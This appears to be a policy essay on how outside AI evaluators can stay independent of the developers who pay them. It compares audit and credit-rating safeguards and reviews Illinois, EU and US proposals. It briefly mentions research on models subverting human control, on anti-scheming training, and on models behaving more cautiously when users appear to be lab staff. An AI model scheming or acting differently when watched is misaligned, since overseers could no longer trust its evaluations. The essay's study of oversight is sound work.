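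Softened findings are even harder to detect than missing ones. If "the safeguards failed" is changed to "the safeguards could be improved" before publication, the final report shows no sign of the change. Researchers could measure such changes if evaluators published the draft they first sent to the developer alongside the final version. METR did something close to this in May, when it published both its original review of Anthropic's report and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. In the original, METR wrote that if it had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably disagree with the company's conclusion.

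## Which audit and rating safeguards would work for AI evaluators?

Disclosure, cooling-off periods and an oversight board that inspects evaluators could probably carry over from auditing to AI evaluation without much change. Limits on how much one client may pay, and rules that force a whole organisation to give up a client, would be much harder to apply because there are few large developers and few organisations able to test their models. None of these safeguards alone would give evaluators access to information that a developer prefers to keep private.

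### How AI evaluation differs from audits and ratings

A large audit firm may have hundreds of clients, but an evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of developers to work for. There are also few evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on such models. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors but doesn't audit companies itself, has more staff than all the nonprofits and institutes had working on these models.

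Developers also control how much time evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks for a test and often have only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months.

Auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules. AI evaluators have no agreed level of risk that a model must stay below, and they often don't state their criteria for a pass, so a lenient evaluator can choose an easier test without falsifying anything. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI companies to bring in outside assessors, but *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave both terms undefined.

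A developer can change a model the day after an evaluation, or even during it, whereas last year's accounts stay the same after an audit. Brundage and colleagues say that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically after a material change to the model or its safeguards, though there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

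Investors can see when a bond defaults, but the worst harms from AI may be rare or take years to appear. Suppose an evaluator approves ten models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. It has about a 60% chance of seeing no disasters in five years. If it were more lenient and the risk were 3% per model, that chance would still be about 22%. Reputation can't do much to discipline an evaluator whose mistakes can stay hidden for that long.

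AI evaluations are easier to check than audits or ratings because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A second team can then repeat a test on the same version, much as engineers repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat.

### An evaluator with four clients

Suppose an evaluator's only income is $3 million a year from each of four developers, and it spends $11 million a year, mostly on salaries. If one developer left, the evaluator would lose a quarter of its income and have to find another $2 million or dismiss almost a fifth of its staff.

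Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators avoid depending heavily on any one client. They note that financial regulators usually set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but suspect that AI may need a higher one. The arithmetic supports them, because four clients that each pay less than 15% of an evaluator's income together provide less than 60% of it, and the rest has to come from elsewhere.

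| Situation | Total income | Income from other sources | Share from each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, no limit | $12 million | None | 25% |
| Four developers, 15% limit | $20 million | $8 million | 15% |
| Four developers, 10% limit | $30 million | $18 million | 10% |
| Rotation bars work for one developer | $9 million | None | 33% |
| Rotation bars work for two developers | $6 million | None | 50% |

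Limiting each client to 15% of an evaluator's business would reduce the incentive to flatter clients. An evaluator gains from flattery when the client's share of its business is larger than the chance of exposure, so the limit lowers the chance of exposure needed to keep the evaluator honest from 25% to 15%. The limit would help much less if one harsh report led all four developers to look for a friendlier evaluator.

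The evaluator could raise the missing $8 million from donors, governments or companies that use AI. It could also charge developers less, but would then have less money to test their models. If it refused all fees, it would meet any limit, but a developer could still deny it access and leave it with only three developers to study.

Rotation would make the evaluator more dependent on each client. Under a five-year limit with four years away, it couldn't replace a departing client, because it already works for every developer in the example. Over a nine-year cycle it would average about 2.2 clients, each providing close to half of its income. The field would also need nearly twice as many organisations to do the same work.

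Rotation would still weaken a developer's threat to leave, as it seems to have done for companies in Italy. But a new evaluator may not bring a fresh view if it has ties to the old one. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member who was once METR's chief operating officer had also been a founding advisor to Transluce. Few specialist evaluators have existed long enough to have worked with a developer for a decade, so for now a rule requiring developers to change evaluators would have high costs and fix little.

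### Rotating people

Embedded evaluators can become too friendly with a developer's staff within months. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

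An evaluator could reduce this risk without giving up the client by rotating its staff every six or twelve months. Bringing them back to the evaluator's own office for a while would be safer than sending them to another developer, because they would take knowledge of one company's secrets to its competitor, which Brundage and colleagues list as a concern about shared auditors. However, a small evaluator might have only one expert on a subject, and each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems.

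### Bans on other services

An evaluator shouldn't test safeguards that it helped to build. Desai gives the example of a firm that designs a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. A ban on this would have few drawbacks, because another organisation could do the design work.

The line is harder to draw for research. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's anti-scheming training, and its current pilot examines whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. The earlier work is probably compatible with the pilot because Apollo tested the training method rather than designing it. If Apollo had helped to design the method, it would now have a reason to find that the method worked.

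A ban also shouldn't stop evaluators from suggesting fixes. Security testers routinely break into a company's systems, recommend fixes and then test again, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to make recommendations too. An evaluator could explain what is wrong with a monitoring system and what a better one must detect, then leave the developer to build it.

A rule should prohibit evaluators from making significant sales of other products or services to the developers they evaluate, which is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for in its letter on embedded evaluators. The rule should allow sales to everybody else, because a ban on all other business would go too far. The evaluator in the example needs $8 million from outside the four developers to meet the 15% limit, and it might earn some of this by selling tools to banks or hospitals.

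### Disclosing fees, computing power and access

Evaluators could, at almost no cost, publish what each developer pays them. The figures should include free computing power, valued at the price the evaluator would otherwise pay. For example, an evaluator might receive $10 million from donors and free tokens worth $2 million from one developer. Although the evaluator takes no fees, that developer provides about 17% of its resources, which would exceed a 15% limit that counted support in kind.

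Readers need to know what evidence an evaluator couldn't discuss, as well as its financial ties. METR published its October assessment of Anthropic with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss after the company's redactions. Such a table can't replace the missing evidence, but readers can use it to see which conclusions they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of evaluators' affiliations and financial interests.

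To prevent ratings shopping, a developer would also need to disclose every outside evaluation it commissioned, including those it stopped or didn't publish. An evaluator can't provide a full list because it may not know who else the developer hired.

Disclosure is mainly useful because others can enforce limits on conflicts only if they know the conflicts exist. It works less well as a remedy for bias, because without a standard for passing an evaluation, readers would find it even harder than shareholders do to correct for a conflict.

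### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period would require people to wait before evaluating a former employer, or before taking a job at a developer they have evaluated. This would reduce the influence of loyalty to old colleagues and the hope of a job offer. Brundage and colleagues recommend both kinds of waiting period.

Rules should also cover evaluators' past consulting for developers. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. The researcher later coauthored a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model. AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment would not have revealed this tie, although the tie doesn't make the evaluation wrong.

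A waiting period wouldn't keep people out of the field entirely, because someone who has just left OpenAI could still evaluate Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The exception would be someone who kept OpenAI shares and so stood to gain from a harsh report on a rival. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They note, however, that former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly.

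Brundage and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who needs a recent employee's knowledge hire that person for a narrow technical task and have someone else lead the audit. Similarly, according to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let experts with relevant company ties discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

The leader could be a figurehead for the conflicted expert. Brundage and colleagues reply that this can happen under any rules, and that requiring leaders to sign their findings may help. The arrangement at least makes someone without the conflict answerable for the conclusion.

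A waiting period before staff can join a developer may burden evaluators more, since it could discourage recruits who hope to work at one later. A short wait, combined with immediate disclosure of any discussions about a job with a developer, would be a reasonable start.

### An oversight board that inspects evaluators

Inspection is among the safeguards with the best evidence in auditing, and it should be easier in AI because tests can be repeated. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Governments would have final approval of its standards. Several governments could appoint and remove board members to keep any one government from controlling it, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

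The board would need a legal right to see confidential material, or developers could decide which evaluations it could inspect. The board could then ask a second evaluator with the same access to repeat part of an evaluation.

Suppose the board repeats one evaluation in five at random, a repeat always exposes softened findings, and exposure puts the evaluator out of business. The evaluator then faces a 20% chance of exposure each time it softens a report. That risk wouldn't deter it from softening a report to keep a client that provides 25% of its income, but it would if the client provided only 15%. Random inspection and a limit on the share of income from any one client may therefore work together when neither would be enough alone.

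Real inspections would be less certain. Krywko describes research in which Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI labs. Two honest teams could therefore get different results, so a board should treat a difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of leniency.

A board can check how an evaluator reached a judgment about what future models might do, even though it can't repeat the judgment itself. Inspectors could compare the first draft with the published report, read the developer's requests for changes, and see whether the evaluator dropped any planned tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend choosing the questions, measures and criteria for success before the results are known, and recording the developer's objections. Inspectors could check all of this before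 anyone agrees on how safe a model has to be.

The main difficulty is staffing, because a board would recruit from the same small pool as the evaluators and developers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk fields in *Public vs Private Bodies* and estimated that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a market the size of the United States or the EU. They call the estimate rough, and it assumes the body carries out some of the most sensitive tests itself. A board that only inspected other evaluators should need fewer people, at least while the field is small.

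### Liability for a bad evaluation

Investors can sue an auditor over a misleading opinion. Making evaluators liable for harms they failed to predict would create similar pressure to be careful, but the damages could be far more than they could pay. An evaluator that earns $12 million a year would owe $50 million if a model caused $5 billion of damage and a court held the evaluator responsible for 1% of it.

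Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators might respond by refusing to test the most dangerous systems, which most need outside testing. Rating agencies did something similar in 2010, when they refused to let issuers quote their ratings. An evaluator might also fill every report with warnings to protect itself, and readers would learn little from them. If the developer had changed the model since the test, a court would struggle to decide whether the evaluator had made a mistake.

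A narrower rule could make evaluators liable for false statements about their own work, such as hiding a payment or claiming to have run a test they skipped. Evaluators could avoid liability by telling the truth, and a court could decide these cases from records without judging whether the evaluator should have foreseen a disaster.

Evaluators also need protection from developers. A company could sue over a report that made its share price fall, and even a weak case could ruin a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour for evaluators who work in good faith and follow established practices. They add that the safe harbour mustn't result in neither the evaluator nor the developer being responsible for harm.

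### Grading independence by degrees

Auditing rules generally treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- **Control of the auditor.** A review by the agent or its operators scores 0, and a second team in the same organisation scores 1. A separate organisation that the developer pays scores 2. To score 3, somebody else must appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access.
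- **Shared technology.** An AI auditor that uses the same model and tools as the system it is checking scores 0. The score rises as they share less.
- **Reliability of the evidence.** An agent's own account of what it did scores 0, and ordinary logs that its provider controls score 1. Signed records with an outside witness score 2. Records score 3 if secure technology also prevents the provider from inventing them in the first place.

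The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an evaluator can fail on any one of them. Reforms that concentrate on money may therefore not raise it. If an evaluator bases its conclusions on a developer's unsigned logs, the audit gets at most a 1, even if a regulator appoints and pays the evaluator.

An evaluator also gets limited credit on the first scale for refusing fees. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has no enforceable right of access, so it would not meet the conditions for a 3. On the second scale, free tokens have another drawback. An evaluator that uses a developer's model to examine that developer's AI agents may miss faults that the model and the agents share, unless a person or a different kind of system repeats the important checks.

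Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a well-equipped outside auditor paid by the developer would find and report about 84% of the faults a system had missed, compared with 93% for one appointed by a regulator. The gap comes entirely from an assumption that the developer-paid auditor reports 90% of what it finds and the regulator-appointed one reports everything, so these figures aren't evidence about real auditors.

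Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that a 2 on one scale may not mean the same as a 2 on another, so the overall grade is fairly crude. The separate scores are more useful because they show which weakness to fix. Regulators could require more independence where the danger is greater. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest at least a 2 on every scale for high-risk systems, and a 3 for control and evidence where safety is critical.

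### Would strict rules exclude the best evaluators?

Strict independence rules could disqualify many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Brundage and colleagues note that many of these experts own shares in AI developers. A 15% limit on the share of fees from one client would probably rule out Apollo, which works mostly for OpenAI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would be difficult even if the rules excluded no one.

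If the rules drove these people out, developers might hire firms that have no conflicts but understand little about AI. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where overseers without their own technical expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps". A skilled evaluator with a known conflict may well find more than an independent one who doesn't know where to look. Desai adds that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers.

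This is a good argument against a strict fee limit or firm rotation today, but a poor one against disclosure, which excludes nobody, or against barring evaluators from testing safeguards they built. Brundage and colleagues would allow exceptions to rules on cooling-off periods and shareholdings if the evaluator justifies and prominently discloses them.

The supply of evaluators can also grow. Demand for product testing eventually produced a large industry of test laboratories. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills needed. Some of these researchers will later want jobs at AI companies, so they would need cooling-off rules too.

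Automation may help a small team do more, but it can't fully replace a larger pool of evaluators. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Exceptions for scarce experts should have an end date that regulators review as the field grows. The SEC twice extended its exemptions for two small rating agencies, and AI evaluators with an exception will also have reasons to ask for more time.

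## What do laws and reform proposals say about who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

Illinois and the European Union both expect developers of the most advanced AI models to bring in outside evaluators, and both let the developers choose them. A bill in the US Congress would do the same but limit the choice to a list of licensed organisations. Other proposals would take the choice away from developers, but each would make evaluators depend on something else, such as a common fund, a federal agency, an insurer or a government budget.

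### Illinois: the developer hires its auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require outside audits of AI developers. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire a third party each year to audit them.

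Under the act, the developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Goodfire, for example, could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but the term presumably doesn't cover an auditor's hope of getting next year's contract, since that would rule out almost any paid auditor.

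The Illinois act sets no limit on how long an auditor can serve the same developer, what else it can sell to that developer, or how much of its income can come from one client. It also creates no board to inspect the auditors. Illinois has left out most of what Congress added to company auditing in 2002. The act does require each report to list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor has to sign it.

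Developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, but can make them read it on the premises and forbid copying and note-taking. The auditors' task is fairly narrow. They check whether the developer has met the act's requirements and followed the framework it must publish on how it manages catastrophic risks. If that framework sets a lax threshold for help with biological weapons and the developer stays within it, the auditor can report that the developer complied.

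TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, warned that Illinois was asking private companies to make highly subjective safety judgments without national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. The auditors' narrow task reduces this problem, because comparing a company's conduct with its own written policy takes less judgment than deciding how much risk is acceptable. But the public also learns less from a clean report about whether a model is safe.

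The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It can redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), notes that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them.

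Developers may also be able to shop for an auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers might hold a trial audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems early. A developer could also hold trial audits with several firms and later hire the most lenient, since the act doesn't require anyone to publish a trial audit. A developer that skips the required audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.01% of that revenue.

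### Europe: independence on a scale

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers can show compliance by other methods, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

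A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess its model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer must give them deep access, including to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The developer finds the evaluator and presumably pays, unless the evaluator has other funding. The developer then describes the outside evaluations in a report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the regulator learns more than the public does.

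A developer is exempt from using an outside evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become a loophole, because a developer that offers two weeks of access and a low fee may well find nobody willing to do the work. The AI Office will have to decide whether such an offer counts as a reasonable effort. Outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure when experts drafted the code, according to interface, a European think tank.

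The AI Office is still working out what independence means. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 where the office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations asked for clearer criteria, including on financial and management independence. The office published its replies on 21 October but said its views might change.

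If an ordinary fee counts as financial influence, commercial evaluators such as Apollo Research would score badly on this criterion; if it doesn't, the criterion will mainly apply to shareholdings and control. Strong technical skills could also make up for weak independence in the scoring, unless the office sets a minimum for each. The office chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so it took advice on the criteria from organisations that the criteria may affect.

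### Who would choose and who would pay?

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer, from a government list | The developer, directly |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Contributions from developers |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Fees from developers that opt in |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, which may do the work itself | The developer's premiums |
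| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers |

### Licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, would create licensed private evaluators called independent verification organisations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

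The requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, write rules on their conflicts of interest and require them to report their funding sources. Each developer would choose which licensed verifier to hire.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment is harder than any Illinois requires of its auditors, and a verifier that wanted to please its client could easily find enough benefits to justify a favourable answer.

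The bill has better rules on who sees the results. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't remove anything before the government saw it. If officials thought the public version left out too much, they could have the redactions reviewed. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding.

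Weil objects that verifiers are rewarded for leniency when developers choose them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is inadequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers would have a reputation to protect, because no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but it gives verifiers a reason to be quick and cheap, and strict verification is likely to take longer and cost more.

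The bill's better safeguard against leniency is the threat of losing the licence. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the penalty depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a verifier with three equal clients would still profit from leniency unless it carried more than about a 33% chance of losing the licence. The exception for identified problems might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem.

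Losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for a verifier, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over disasters. Victims could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it.

Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, but concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. Congress could keep the licences and have the Commerce Department assign verifiers by lot. This would be a fairly small change to the bill, because the department would already have a list of qualified organisations. A lottery would be worthwhile only if there were enough verifiers.

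The FRONTIER Act could also displace the Illinois audits before they begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's clause on state rules targets. Developers would still have a yearly compliance audit under the bill, which copies Illinois's terms on hiring and payment almost word for word.

States have tried milder versions. According to Weil, Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. A California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a shield from liability, but it failed this session.

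### A fund that developers pay into

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year per company at mid-2025 spending levels. Koivula and Tlaie compare this amount to what large American companies pay for their audits. Donors could also contribute to the fund.

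An evaluator that upset one developer could still get work from the fund, as long as the fund was independent. But the proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Developers could then influence which evaluators are chosen through the fund's rules or by threatening to stop paying.

Contributions based on spending would make this threat worse. Suppose one developer spends $100 billion a year and four others spend $20 billion each. The fund would receive $50 million from the first and $10 million from each of the others, so the largest spender would provide 56% of its income. The Public Oversight Board, which relied on dues from American audit firms, had the same weakness.

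Koivula and Tlaie reply that an independent nonprofit should run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators, giving them a protected way to report interference, and punishing developers that retaliate.

A nonprofit manager helps with day-to-day decisions, but it can't stop a member from leaving. Multi-year funding commitments from developers would help more, and a compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB would help most. The fund would also need some power over access, because a developer could give even an excellent evaluator only a few days with a finished model. Members could agree on minimum access when they joined, but a voluntary fund could do little about a company that broke the agreement.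 The Frontier Model Forum (2025) regards outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal safety work, and its members may be reluctant to give outsiders much more power than that.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. This is close to what the Franken amendment would have done for credit ratings. It also resembles the system in Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them.

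Putting a federal body in charge of evaluation would expose it to politics. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves write that two Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and given parties more influence over them. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. Recent turnover at the PCAOB shows how quickly such a body can change.

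An administration that favoured a particular developer could accredit lenient auditors or find a reason to drop a critical one. It would have less chance to interfere with assignments if software picked the auditor at random, as it now does in Gujarat. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave the testing to private auditors, so officials wouldn't write the findings. The remaining risk is mostly in accreditation, and the clearinghouse could reduce it by publishing its criteria and letting auditors appeal to a court.

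The opt-in fees may be a bigger weakness than politics, because a developer that expects a critical report can stay out of the scheme and hire its own evaluator. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the clearinghouse to help new auditors enter the market. This matters because a developer could partly predict the result of a lottery among very few auditors. If the clearinghouse had accredited four, and two had conflicts of interest with a particular developer, that developer would know it was getting one of the other two.

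Developers that opt out of audits could lose customers. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Miles Brundage says that large businesses may demand audits before they buy AI models, and that insurers or investors could also push developers towards audits. Brundage's institute campaigns for such audits, and its funders include the AI Underwriting Company.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

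Weil would replace developer-chosen verifiers with mandatory liability insurance. A developer would pay premiums to an insurer, which would assess the developer's risks itself or hire someone else to do it. The developer would still fund the evaluation, but a lenient one would cost the insurer money.

For example, an insurer might cover a developer for up to $2 billion of damage, believing that there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would use up the whole amount. It would then expect to pay out an average of $20 million a year. If its evaluator missed a problem and the true chance is 3%, the average would be $60 million. The insurer would pay $40 million a year more than it expected, so it has a strong reason to hire a better evaluator.

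Compulsory insurance could also solve the problem of access. Few evaluators have had the leverage to insist on examining a model, but a developer that needs insurance before it can release one can't easily refuse its insurer.

The main difficulty is that insurers may not be able to tell a 1% annual risk from a 3% one. They normally set prices from thousands of past claims, and there are hardly any for AI catastrophes. Even if the true risk were 3% a year, an insurer would have about a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its managers might take this as proof that the price was right. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, even though cyberattacks happen all the time.

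CSIS thinks the basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how those models are governed or whether the customers' safeguards exist. An insurer that could check these things could charge careful developers less than careless ones, even without knowing the exact chance of disaster. This is a reasonable reply for ordinary harms, but it means insurers need good evaluations before insurance can help produce them.

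The reply is weaker for the largest disasters. If a model caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would pay only $2 billion, so it would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Having money at stake also doesn't guarantee good judgment, as banks learned when they kept tranches of their own CDOs.

Insurance also depends on courts making developers pay for the harm they cause, which is why Koivula and Tlaie say robust liability laws are necessary. A law like California's failed bill would work against insurance, because an insurer has little reason to investigate a developer nobody can sue.

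### Testing by the government itself

A government could also test the models with its own staff and public money. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that state evaluators have special expertise in national security risks.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model. The Commission can also call on a scientific panel it set up to support the AI Office's enforcement. In March 2026 it published draft rules for such proceedings. The Future of Life Institute (2026) warned in its comments that evaluators' access affects how rigorous their work is and how far others can trust it.

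American officials have much less power. King notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, has no authority to regulate, and wants Congress to invest heavily in its technical staff. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the center through 2029. That is just over a quarter of the 2026 budget of the PCAOB, which only has to inspect auditors. A public body that tried to do all the testing would also have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

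However, a government laboratory could repeat a random sample of private evaluations instead of testing everything. If five developers each commissioned two evaluations a year, the laboratory could check one in five by repeating two. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order repeat assessments, but it would not stop the department from asking the same verifier to check its own work. Having a public laboratory do the repeat assessments would provide a second opinion from people the developer neither chose nor paid.
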